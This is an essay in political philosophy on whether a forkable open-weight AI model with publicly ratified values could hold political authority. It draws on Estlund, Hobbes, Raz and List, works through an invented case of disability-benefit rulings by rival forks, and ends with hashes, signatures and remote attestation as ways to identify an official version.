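# Can an AI model that anyone can alter hold political authority?

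## Open-weight models, democratically chosen values and political authority

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some people propose that such a model could one day govern legitimately, making decisions that citizens would have a duty to obey, provided that the citizens had chosen its values. The proposal offers an answer to the old philosophical question of what gives anybody a right to rule. However, if anyone can alter the model, it might not keep the values that the citizens chose.

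Full AI rule is hypothetical, but AI systems already shape many public decisions. The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, writes that they already govern by ranking speech, filtering applicants and sorting claims. Abiri cites a survey of AI use across 142 US federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies, with closer studies of bodies such as the Social Security Administration and the patent office. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, makes a similar case about search engines, social media and online marketplaces, which shape how people deal with one another through them. Lazar thinks this power can be proper if it aims at justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by those with the authority to use it. A company that makes its ranking system more accurate addresses the ends, but does not make its procedures legitimate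 or give itself the authority to use that power.

### Weights, fine-tuning and forks

A model's weights determine how it turns an input into an output. Training usually happens in two rounds, which Lazar describes for language models. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions, or reward it for outputs that people or another program rate highly. Developers use fine-tuning to shape the model's behavior and, as far as they can, its values. Both rounds change the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further.

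The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a range of arrangements for who can access a model and its weights. Some companies keep a model for internal use. Others let the public use it through an app or an API, which lets outside programs send requests, and a few let customers fine-tune it through the company's own service. These models are all closed, meaning that the owner keeps the weights and can monitor use and withdraw access. When a model is open-weight, other people get a copy of the weights. "Open source" usually implies releasing the training code and data as well, which most developers who publish weights keep back. But the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model, which is what matters for whether it can hold political authority.

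Publication is also permanent. Bengio and colleagues explain that taking a file down from a hosting site does not delete the copies people have already saved, and that developers cannot make anyone install a correction. They estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so a public body that chose an open model would still get a capable one.

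Suppose a town uses an open-weight model to rank applications for garden allotments, and residents have voted to put the people who have waited longest first. One resident downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on invented decisions that put people who live near the site first, and runs the result at home. This leaves the town's copy unchanged and creates a fork, an altered version that is used or developed separately. The fork may write in the same tone and have nearly the same name, but it puts different people at the top of the list.

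### How a public could choose a model's values

At present, the company that builds a model generally chooses its values. Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed a method called Constitutional AI, in which the company writes down principles and training rewards outputs that fit them and penalises those that do not. In January 2026 it published a 79-page constitution for Claude. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, admires the document but objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values for a system that people use in dozens of countries. Publishing the text, Abiri argues, does not make that team accountable to those people.

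*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that a country's public write the constitution instead. The procedure follows an hourglass shape taken from the study of ordinary constitution-making, with broad participation at the start and end and a small group in the middle. It starts with public education, through schools, workshops and campaigns, because few people yet know enough about AI to take part usefully. People then put forward principles and worries in hearings and online consultations. Next, a small group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups drafts the text in private, so that its members can bargain and change their minds. The draft goes back to the public for debate and ratification, by referendum or by a vote of an elected body. Developers would then have to train their most capable models on the ratified text.

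Abiri also proposes a court that would hear complaints that an AI system had violated the constitution and build up a body of precedents. Retraining working models after every judgment would be too expensive, so those precedents would mostly shape later models. If the public changed its mind, it would usually have to wait for new models to reflect the change.

Abiri calls this a thought experiment, and it assumes that training on a written constitution does what its developers claim. The plan is meant to make AI power acceptable, which falls well short of handing government to an AI. Abiri doubts that even a publicly accountable model could take part in the shared judgment and argument that give democratic law its legitimacy. Anyone who uses the drafting procedure to support a ruling AI has to either set this doubt aside or answer it.

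Parts of the procedure were tried in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, invited a roughly representative sample of about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for a constitution. Researchers then trained a model on the result. The public's constitution and the company's overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. This is decent evidence that a public can supply usable principles, but weak evidence about authority, because the company kept the decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale of public control over such decisions. At the lowest level, an organisation decides alone. At higher levels, the public gives advice, then makes decisions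 that the organisation may veto, then makes binding ones. At the top, it also controls when and how such decisions happen. The 2023 experiment informed Anthropic's work, and the company used one clause from it to train a model that it released, but nothing obliged Anthropic to go further.

None of Abiri's stages requires anyone to publish weights. Ovadya and colleagues likewise separate democratic control of AI from the looser use of "democratisation" to mean that AI is open and accessible. A public can govern a closed model, and a developer can publish weights without consulting anyone. The proposal for a ruling AI calls for both open weights and democratic control, for reasons that come from a theory of authority.

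### Authority, legitimacy and mandate

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. Where a government has political authority, its decisions create a duty to obey. For Estlund, commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. For example, if a state's demand for tax creates no moral duty to pay, the state lacks authority on that point. If it would be wrong to jail a citizen for not paying, the state acts illegitimately when it does so. A state could lack both authority and legitimacy and still have a great deal of power. Philosophers dispute how far legitimacy depends on the procedure behind a decision and how far on the quality of its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* sets out the positions.

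Abiri means something else by the word. In both *Public Constitutional AI* and the later work on regulation, legitimacy is sociological: a widespread belief among the governed that power is rightful. That is a fact about opinion, and opinion can be mistaken. A well-run referendum on an AI constitution might produce the belief, and it would remain open whether the model had any right to rule. (From here on "legitimacy" has the moral sense unless the text says otherwise.)

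A mandate is narrower than either. It is what citizens have authorised a power-holder to do, so they can judge the power-holder's conduct against it. In the allotment case, the residents gave a mandate to put the people who had waited longest first. A model that ranked by distance would depart from that mandate, even if distance were the wiser rule.

### Why knowing better does not give a right to rule

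One of the oldest arguments against democracy compares politics to medicine. Nobody votes on how to treat a patient, and political decisions are just as serious, so if some people know best, they should decide. Modern philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy, and a very capable AI looks like the ideal ruler for such a system.

Estlund accepts nearly all of the argument for rule by experts, including that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them. But he denies that this gives those people the right to rule, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, but most people never consented to their government, so a would-be expert ruler needs some other reason why knowledge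 confers authority.

Estlund uses religion to test whether knowledge itself could give someone the authority to rule. Suppose one faith is true, along with everything it implies for politics. If those who know should rule, its believers should rule everyone, including people who sincerely doubt that the faith is true. Someone outside the faith has no reason to accept that arrangement, and Estlund thinks such doubt is a moral reason why being right does not entitle the believers to rule.

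If every doubt could do that, no government could be justified. Estlund requires a justification for rule to be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. The list of what disqualifies a view is open, but it includes the belief that one's own race should rule others and the bare wish to dominate people. A qualified view need not be true. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), an earlier exchange over whether economists should have more say, Estlund's argument required only that some reasonable citizens could have doubts about economists, not that he shared them.

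Estlund's objection differs from scepticism about experts. *Political Authority and Expertise*, a paper that discusses the fallacy Estlund describes, stresses that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise is not available. A good enough AI might one day remove this sceptical objection by supplying the expertise. It could not remove Estlund's objection this way, because his does not depend on the experts being wrong.

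Estlund argues that justifying rule takes more than fairness, since flipping a coin between two policies is perfectly fair and nobody would feel bound by the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A properly conducted trial binds the jailer even when the verdict is mistaken, partly because trials have some tendency to get things right. Democratic laws bind in the same way, within limits, because they come from a procedure that does better than chance and that all qualified views can accept, since it makes no "invidious comparisons" between wiser and less wise citizens. A citizen who would be wrong to refuse consent to such a system is under its authority as if he had consented. Estlund also offers what he calls a conjecture, that no undemocratic arrangement could win the agreement of all qualified views that it would serve justice better.

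Estlund later pressed the opposing case harder in *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019). Adults may overrule young children because children's competence falls far enough short, and he asks whether a large enough gap in competence could likewise justify unequal rule among adults. He concludes that defenders of democracy must answer this challenge, and doesn't suggest that they can't. The fallacy shows that expertise alone is insufficient, but a huge difference in the quality of decisions could still matter, and the gap between a superhuman AI and citizens might be larger than any between two groups of citizens.

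### Why the proposed ruler is public and open

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by the wise fail when the wise ruler is an AI. Donahue still rejects AI rule, arguing that it would leave a people too little chance to build a record of moral achievement together. One of the popular objections might fail on Estlund's own terms. Giving graduates extra votes ranks some citizens above others, but if an AI ruled everybody, no citizen would be ranked above another or hold a legal power over anyone else that the other lacked.

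That holds only as long as no person controls the machine. A closed model has an owner who can retrain it or switch it off, so the citizens would be ruled by the owner. This is why some people demand that a ruling model be public. Many of them also want its weights to be open, so that no firm or ministry keeps the only copy.

Democratic training is supposed to answer the question of what makes the model boss. Test scores can't answer it, since a reasonable citizen may accept that a model is brilliant and still ask who gave it these aims. A constitution that everyone had a chance to shape and ratify is at least the right kind of answer, because it bases authority on a procedure rather than on the model's superior knowledge. It may not be enough, since approving a set of principles gives citizens much less power than an equal vote on the laws. Citizens may also like the constitution but doubt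 that training instilled it. Published weights let outsiders test the model for themselves instead of taking the government's word, though Bengio and colleagues caution that wider scrutiny does not guarantee that anyone finds the flaws.

Each part of the proposal has a reason behind it, but the last part, publishing the weights, creates a problem. It lets doubters inspect the model, but it also lets them alter it. An altered copy has values that no public ratified, and nobody can recall it. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The citizens went through education, consultation, drafting and a vote to settle what their ruler would be like and to have a standard to hold it to, and publishing the weights may undo that.

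## The argument that a forkable model cannot hold authority

Publishing the weights may also leave nothing that could hold authority, because a ruler has to be a particular person or thing, and a model that anyone can alter may not be a particular thing.

No philosopher seems to have set out this argument in full. Critics of rule by algorithm have mostly worried about opacity. Danaher, for example, argues that such rule is illegitimate because its decisions are opaque. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity matters only because it leads to violations of people's rights and of obligations to them. Two other works come closer. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask in *How to Count AIs* how the law can hold AI agents to account when they can copy, split and merge. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel imagines "fission-fusion monsters", beings that divide and merge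 at will, and points out that individual rights presuppose stable, countable persons. Neither work addresses what copying does to a right to rule. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, and several of its parts come from writing about kings, courts and parliaments.

### The premises

1. An agent holds political authority over people only if it is stable. It must remain the same bearer of authority over time and speak with one voice where people disagree. The people it rules must be able to find out who it is, and someone must answer for what it promised.
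2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can make a fork with different values, and nobody can recall it.
3. A model that anyone can fork is not one stable agent.
4. So a model with published weights cannot hold political authority, however carefully the citizens chose its values.

The premise about publication is factual and fairly secure. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Safeguards are not the same as values that a public has ratified, but fine-tuning can remove either. The premises about stability are philosophical and much easier to dispute.

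It helps to have a case to try them on. Suppose a country's assembly ratifies a set of values, trains a model on them, gives the model the power to decide disability benefit claims, and publishes the weights. By law, the benefit goes to anyone who cannot earn a living and has no other adequate support. Three groups then retrain the model:

- A political party thinks the model is too generous, so it trains a fork to expect more work from claimants and puts it on the party website.
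- A city council, which processes claims for the national benefits office, trains a fork that counts the wages of relatives in the same home as support. It installs this fork in its own offices without telling anyone.
- A foreign state trains a fork that turns down people from one border province, and offers it on a website that copies the name and look of the official service.

Ines lives in the city and has a back injury that limits her to about five hours of work a week. She applies to the national office, and the official version awards her the benefit. Her file then goes to the city for payment, where the council's fork refuses the claim because her sister, who lives with her, has a job. Ines now has two conflicting rulings on one claim, both from models presented as the assembly's.

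### The same bearer over time

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) is the classic statement of the idea that a people needs a single ruler to act for it. In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes calls anyone who speaks or acts for others an artificial person. Authority is the right to act that the people represented, whom he calls "authors", have given their representative. A crowd has many wills and can act as one person only when a single representative acts for all of it, so its unity lies in the representative. On this view, a divided country that authorises one model gains a way to act as a country, but loses it if the model turns into many models.

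The holder of authority doesn't have to keep the same body, though. In *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan*, Hoye (2024) quotes Hobbes as saying that he was writing about the seat of power, not the men who sit in it. Christian List and Philip Pettit similarly argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a court or a company can be an agent in its own right while its members come and go, provided that its beliefs and aims are coherent enough to act on. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) adds that such a group, if it qualifies as a moral agent, can bear responsibility over and above that of its members.

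The official version and its forks might avoid this problem by forming one group agent and settling Ines's claim by voting. Suppose the official version, the party's fork and the council's fork each answer three questions about her.

| | Is she unable to earn a living? | Does she lack other support? | Should she get the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party's fork | No | Yes | No |
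| Council's fork | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities of the forks hold that Ines meets each of the two conditions for the benefit, but a majority also holds that she should not get it. The group's views are inconsistent even though each fork's are consistent. This is the discursive dilemma, which is central to List and Pettit's account of group agency. A group can escape it, for example by voting only on the conditions and applying the law to the results, but only if all its members follow the same procedure. Forks have no such procedure, or even a membership list. Hobbes allowed that a majority could speak for an assembly of representatives, but voting, like individual rights, requires individuals who can be counted, and anyone who dislikes the result of a vote among forks can run another thousand copies overnight.

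So the forks together are not one agent, but that doesn't mean the official version has stopped being one. The national office decides Ines's claim using the same weights as when the assembly approved the model, and nothing the party or the council did has changed them.

A year later, the assembly retrains the official version to correct some mistakes. The update and the council's fork are then both altered copies of the original model, and the council may have altered its copy less. In that case, the fork would have the better claim to rule if resemblance to the original decided the matter. That can't be right, so something other than the weights must make the update the same ruler as before. The obvious candidate is the assembly's decision to adopt it.

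### One voice

Even a ruler with a clear identity is no use if people get conflicting orders. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of what an authority's orders do, called the service conception. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) sets out its parts. An authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. It must also be more important to act well on the matter than to decide for oneself. The authority should weigh the reasons that already apply to its subjects, and its directive then replaces those reasons.

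Placani explains the replacement by comparing the authority to a judge. Once the judge has heard both sides and given a verdict, the parties cannot act on the arguments that the verdict has dealt with. Raz calls a directive an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It excludes those reasons rather than outweighing them. It also does not depend on the content of the directive. If the same authority had ordered the opposite, people would have had the same kind of reason to do the opposite.

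Conflicting rulings are therefore much worse than conflicting advice. A city clerk who receives conflicting advice about Ines can follow whichever seems more sensible. But a clerk who treats a ruling as binding must set aside the reasons against it, and the official ruling is to pay her while the fork's is to refuse. Choosing the more sensible ruling would reopen the question that a ruling is meant to settle. Viehoff (2016) notes in *Authority and Expertise* that, in general, nobody can treat two sources as authorities over the same subject if they may disagree.

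Viehoff also explains why most citizens must have reason to obey the *same* authority, rather than each having some authority or other. Viehoff calls this the convergence condition. States claim to bind nearly everyone in a territory, and they do jobs, such as settling who owns what or how to look after the poorest, that succeed only if enough people act on the same decision. With benefits, for example, Ines's landlord, her bank and the tax office all need the same answer about whether she has this income.

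In the example, the one-voice requirement fails for Ines, for the clerks who handle her file and for other claimants in her city. It is met for a claimant in another city, who has only one ruling. The party's fork doesn't cause a failure, because its refusal of Ines has no more standing than a newspaper column calling the benefits office too lenient. That would change if party members in the benefits office began to act on the refusal.

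### Knowing who the authority is

In another chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of Civil Laws*, Hobbes says that a command needs sufficient signs, since people cannot otherwise know how to obey. Raz went further and argued that an authority has no authority unless its subjects can know who it is and what it has directed. In a passage quoted by Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, Raz reasons that an authority exists to help people act better on their reasons, and that they can rely on that help only if they have reliable beliefs about its identity and its directives.

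Kirby finds it unclear whether Raz requires people to actually hold this belief. Requiring it fits Raz's claim that people who obey an authority remain self-reliant, because they use their own judgment to recognise it. Dropping the requirement fits his view that a state may act on true beliefs about a good life that some citizens reject. The difference matters for forks, because if authority required actual belief, the foreign state could cancel the national office's authority over anyone its website fooled. That seems wrong, since a person taken in by a forged tax letter still owes the real tax. It is more plausible to require only that people *could* find out, with reasonable effort, which system is the real one.

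Viehoff argues that when authority rests on expertise, people must be better at identifying the expert and the expert's orders than at judging the original question, because the expert is meant to make up for their unreliable judgment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claimant in the border province would judge correctly what she owes and is owed 80% of the time, while the official version is right 95% of the time and the foreign fork 10% of the time. If the fork is so convincing that she can pick out the official version only 60% of the time, following "the model" gives her the right answer in 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61% of cases. She would then do better on her own, even though the official version is unaltered and more reliable than she is. She gains from obeying only if she can pick out the official version more than about 82% of the time.

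Ines can't solve this by choosing whichever version gives the best rulings. Viehoff points out that people judge a moral expert's record by their own considered moral views, because they have no other standard. In a country where those views differ, people will therefore choose different experts. The party's supporters would find its fork wise, but Ines would not. People could instead follow an agreed outward mark, such as an official seal, but Viehoff warns that if they do not know why the mark is supposed to indicate good judgment, they will not notice when it stops doing so.

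Placani's criticism threatens this whole line of thought. She doubts that anyone can know an authority to be legitimate by Raz's tests, for three reasons:

- The tests may show that people do well to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, which is not evidence that it is.
- People may have no way to compare the value of acting correctly with the value of deciding for themselves.
- What counts as acting correctly may be too vague for anyone to tell whether obedience has improved it.

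If Placani is right, the knowability requirement also rules out the authority of every human government, and forks make no special difference. The argument can survive only if the requirement is weakened so that people must be able to know which system is the benefits office's model, but not that the model deserves obedience. Placani's doubts are about whether anything deserves obedience, while a counterfeit mainly makes it harder to tell which system is the office's.

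The argument also needs a reason for requiring this knowledge even when the ruler's authority does not rest on expertise. Viehoff derives his version of the requirement from the way experts help people, but the proposed ruler's authority comes from a democratic procedure. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that whoever governs them does so legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar ties this publicity requirement to individual liberty, equality between citizens and collective self-determination, which matter whether or not the ruler is an expert.

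In the example, people who use the foreign website fail to identify the authority, and they may have no practical way to identify it if the copy is good enough. Ines may also fail, because the council never told her it had changed the model. Visitors to the party's website don't have this problem if the party labels its fork honestly.

### Someone to answer for the promise

Citizens who ratify a model's values also want to be able to complain when it departs from those values. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin criticised Hobbes for reducing representation to authorisation, which leaves the representative free to do almost anything afterwards. On a rival view, a representative is someone who must eventually answer for what they did. Pitkin thought this was also incomplete, because it leaves largely open how representatives should act in the meantime.

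*Rethinking Representation* (2003), by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, describes several ways in which representatives answer to voters. In promissory representation, candidates make promises and voters later judge whether they kept them. A ratified constitution for an AI looks like a promise of this kind. In gyroscopic representation, voters choose a representative whose own values they expect to guide that person's decisions, without much need for threats or rewards. A model that has absorbed the citizens' values is arguably closer to this second kind, since the prospect of losing the next election would not influence it. The stability of its values then matters more, because if they change, the voters' original choice no longer controls what the model does.

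*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), which sets out tests for any AI in a governing role, borrows a more detailed account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. People must be able to see what an institution did and why, some forum must be able to make it justify its decisions, and bad conduct must have consequences. Ines could have trouble getting any of these. If she asks why she lost her benefit, the national office can say that it approved her claim. The council can say that it used the assembly's model, and if its records do not show which version it ran, nobody can easily contradict it. Abiri warns of "governance by no one", where algorithmic decisions have no comprehensible justification, no identifiable author and no real chance of review. The decision about Ines's benefit has several possible authors, and each can say that another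 was responsible.

Penalties also fail when they are applied to the wrong version. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, so if Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter her. Similarly, if an audit in Ines's city finds unfair refusals by an altered version and the assembly retrains the official one, the altered version will remain uncorrected.

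However, Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks that the forkability argument tends to conflate. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a responsible human, while "thick" identification picks out the AI itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thin identification is enough to help Ines, because the council chose the fork, installed it and can reverse its decision. In later work on AI, List suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. This rule would fit Ines's case, since the council could carry that liability.

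A claimant whom the foreign website turned away is harder to help, because she may know who is responsible and still have no court that can reach them. On Hobbes's account of authority, people are responsible only for what they commissioned, and someone who falsely claims authority binds only himself. The assembly has therefore broken no promise to her, but she still has no income.

Voters also can't tell whether the model they approved has broken its mandate until somebody separates the official version's decisions from the city council's. If refusals rise by a fifth in the national figures, which include the council's decisions, the rise could come from either version.

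### Why this version and not a fork?

Ines might accept that somebody has to decide and still ask why this version should bind her. Estlund's requirement that rule be acceptable to every qualified point of view gives the question moral weight, and forks make it harder to answer. The party's fork began as the same model and may handle medicine and benefits law just as well, so defenders of the official version can no longer point to how well it decides cases, as they could before publication, to explain why it has authority and the fork does not. A citizen who prefers the party's values can also download a ruler she considers better instead of having to imagine one.

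The natural answer is that the assembly ratified the official version's values, and nobody with the right to ratify the party's values did so. This is a good answer to people who simply lost the vote. The losing side in any legislature can draft a law it prefers, but that draft does not release anyone from the law that passed.

A resident of the city can add that the council was elected too. If the council had openly debated and approved its changes, the dispute would be about whether the city or the country should set the rules for benefits. Forking the model would raise no new issue of principle, since federal countries regularly have such disputes.

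A dispute about faithfulness is harder to dismiss. Training does not instil values perfectly, so a fork might follow the ratified text better than the official version does. If the party ran both versions on a thousand past claims and showed that its fork departed from the wording of the constitution less often, it could claim to be carrying out the citizens' mandate rather than asking for release from it. The citizens approved a text that the fork follows more closely, but the assembly adopted the weights of the official version. Ratification does not settle the dispute, because both sides appeal to it.

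Viehoff reports several doubts about acceptability requirements in general, including whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. Those doubts make it less pressing to explain why any one version should be acceptable to everybody, but they do not affect the dispute about faithfulness, which is about what the citizens authorised.

### From "anyone can fork it" to "no stable agent"

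The argument's weakest step is the claim that a model is not one stable agent if anyone can fork it. Forking a model leaves the original unchanged, just as printing an altered copy of the criminal code leaves the law as certain as before. The step seems convincing partly because "the model" can mean two things. It can mean one particular set of weights, which is stable because any fork of it is a different model. It can also mean all the versions descended from the original, which have no settled values as a group, but the citizens never voted to be ruled by the whole group.

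Someone might reply that the mere possibility of alteration is enough to rule out authority, by analogy with Pettit's theory of freedom. As Rost explains it, an agent who has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with people dominates them, even if the agent is kind and never uses it. Perhaps a ruler whose values anyone could change is unstable in the same way, even if nobody changes them. But for Pettit, the agent must be able to interfere with the people concerned, and the party can alter its own copy without changing the one that runs in the national office. If the office automatically installed whatever the public uploaded, the comparison would hold, but the fault would be in the office's security.

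What the argument lacks is a premise saying that forks compete for the same role. Viehoff's point about conflicting authorities shows why it matters, since two sources exclude each other only where they decide the same things and may disagree. A fork that writes bedtime stories is no rival to the benefits office. With the missing premise added, the argument is stronger:

1. An agent holds political authority over people only if it is stable in the ways described above.
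2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the means can fork it, and nobody can recall the forks.
3. Some forks will decide, or claim to decide, the same matters for the same people as the version that the citizens chose.
4. Where this happens, and people have no settled way to tell whose decision counts, the chosen version is not stable in the required sense.
5. So, where it has such rivals, a model with published weights does not hold political authority.

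The conclusion now follows, but it is narrower, because the official version might lose its authority over benefits in Ines's city and keep it everywhere else. The argument also depends on a prediction about how people will use forks, which only empirical evidence can support.

Rival authorities can also arise without open weights. The council could have bought a closed model from a private company and used that to refuse Ines. Countries had rival courts, parliaments and pretenders to the throne before computers existed. Publishing a model's weights makes rivals easier to create and harder to tell apart or remove. A pretender usually needed an army, or at least a plausible claim of descent, whereas the foreign state needed a download, some computing power and a convincing website. That is a serious practical difference, but it does not show that a forkable model is the wrong kind of thing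 to hold authority.

Arbel and colleagues take the problem of copying seriously, but they propose a way to hold AIs that copy themselves accountable. Identifiable humans would own a new kind of company that AIs would run, and the company's acts would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. The AIs could copy and replace themselves while the company remained one legal entity. The proposal is about liability, and it has not been tested against a foreign state skilled at forgery. But it bases identity on a legal arrangement rather than on the weights. Ines likewise needs a rule for which of the two rulings counts, and she and the clerk need a way to check it.

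## The reply that authority belongs to an office and its official version

Legal systems have a rule for deciding which of two conflicting texts counts. Anyone can print a convincing copy of the tax code with the rates cut in half, but it changes nobody's tax bill because no legislature enacted it. The main reply to the forkability argument treats a ruling model the same way. A retrained copy of the benefits model holds no office, so it isn't a rival ruler, just as the altered tax code isn't a rival law. On this view, Ines received only one ruling, from the national office, and her city council then broke the law.

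The reply also covers a fork that follows the ratified constitution more closely than the official version does. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a US tariff act, arguing that the text the president signed lacked a section Congress had passed. The Supreme Court treated the text signed by the presiding officers of the House and Senate as conclusive, so even a perfect record of what Congress passed would not have displaced it. A government could similarly tell the party behind the fork that it has found a good reason to correct the official version, but that the official version still decides until the assembly corrects it. People would then have to live with some mistakes, but otherwise anyone could reopen any benefits decision by producing a better model.

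The comparison with statutes has limits. A statute does nothing until an official applies it, whereas a fork can send out ten thousand refusals on its own. A reader can also find an altered line in a statute by comparing two printings, but nobody can read billions of weights and find the change that made the council's fork count a sister's wages. So defenders of the reply have to explain what the authority belongs to and how anyone could recognise it.

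### Four things that might hold the authority

People who say a model rules might mean the file of weights, the running system, the character users interact with, or the office the model fills.

The file is the easiest to identify, but it would be a strange ruler. An exact copy on Ines's laptop is the same file, so if the file held authority, the copy on her laptop would hold it too. The assembly's yearly update would also replace the ruler, and it would be unclear why the new ruler had to keep the old one's promises. The file alone also doesn't determine the outcome of a claim. The council could leave the weights unchanged and add one sentence to the model's instructions, telling it to treat the wages of relatives in the same home as support, and Ines would lose her benefit even though nobody had made a fork.

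That suggests looking at the whole running system, meaning the weights together with their instructions, tools and permissions. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, stresses how much depends on these additions. A coding model can write a command to change a database, but the command runs only if people have given the surrounding system the necessary access. Likewise, the benefits model can write "refused" on a party's website without stopping any payments. It affects Ines only when somebody connects it to the payment system.

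However, it is hard to say where one running system ends and another begins. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses a version of this problem in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). One machine can serve many conversations at once, and several machines can handle successive parts of one conversation, so the hardware is a poor candidate for what a user is talking to. Chalmers favours something closer to the individual thread of conversation. That may be right for a chatbot, but it would not work for a ruler, because Ines and her neighbour would have different rulers, and each ruler would cease to exist after deciding one claim.

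The character is a more attractive candidate because the citizens debated and ratified its values. It is also the closest match for what Arbel and colleagues call thick identification, which means finding a lasting unit with coherent goals. But a model's character may be less settled than it seems. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, describes a chatbot that plays twenty questions and says it has thought of an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different one that fits all the earlier replies equally well, because it never settled on an object. The paper treats the chatbot as a system playing a part, and the same weights can play many parts. Different weights can also play the same part, so if character conferred authority, a fork that kept the ratified values would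 have as good a claim to rule as the original.

An office avoids these problems because its rules determine who fills it and when. Lawyers developed a version of this idea for kings. Ernst Kantorowicz's *The King's Two Bodies* (1957) describes how judges in Tudor England distinguished the king's natural body, which could be sick or under age, from a political body that never died. They used the distinction in a case about the Duchy of Lancaster to uphold a lease that Edward VI had granted as a boy. A private landowner of his age could have escaped such a lease, but the judges held that the king's political body was never under age.

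The table shows, for each candidate, whether a changed or copied version of the benefits model would still be the same bearer of authority. The answers differ between candidates.

| Candidate | The assembly's yearly update | An exact copy on Ines's laptop | The official weights with the council's added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| File of weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running system | No | No | No |
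| Character | Yes, if its values survive | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Office | Yes | No | Only if the law lets the council add it |

Only the view that authority belongs to the office gives the answers that a working government needs. It also meets the requirement that an authority stay the same over time, since the assembly can correct the model without starting a new government. But an office needs an occupant to decide claims. In a benefits office run by AI, the occupant is the official version, which is the copy, with its settings, that a recognised public procedure has designated to act.

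### Identifying the official version

The assembly could begin by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given string. Trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Anyone who downloads the model can compute its hash and compare it with the assembly's.

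If the two strings match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. But a match doesn't show whether the file follows the constitution or whether anyone ratified it, and the party can publish a hash of its own fork. A mismatch can also be misleading, because engineers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and a copy compressed this way has a different hash even if it decides nearly every claim the same way.

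A digital signature connects the file to an institution. Suppose the assembly appoints a registrar who keeps one key secret and publishes another that matches it. The registrar uses the secret key to sign a short statement that gives the file's hash, the office that this version fills and the dates of its term. Anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved that exact statement, but that person could be a thief or a registrar acting without the assembly's consent. Last year's version still carries a valid signature, so without the dates the council could install a version that the assembly had retired and pass the check.

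Neither step tells Ines what the council's computer actually ran. Remote attestation is meant to do that, and in outline it has four steps:

1. An auditor sends the council's machine a fresh random number.
2. A security chip in the machine, which has recorded hashes of the software as it loaded, puts those hashes and the random number into a report.
3. The chip signs the report with a secret key that its manufacturer can vouch for.
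4. The auditor checks the signature, confirms that the random number is there (so that the council cannot send an old report) and compares the hashes with those the registrar signed.

In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) calls for operators to give this kind of proof without being able to see users' activity. Stanger's example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which already offers such verification to ordinary consumers.

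Attestation shows that a genuine chip recorded certain software on a certain machine, but it doesn't show that Ines's refusal came from that machine unless the machine also signs each decision with a key listed in the report. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted the secret keys from chips of this kind, and someone who has such a key can forge reports. The council owns the machine, so it might be able to do the same.

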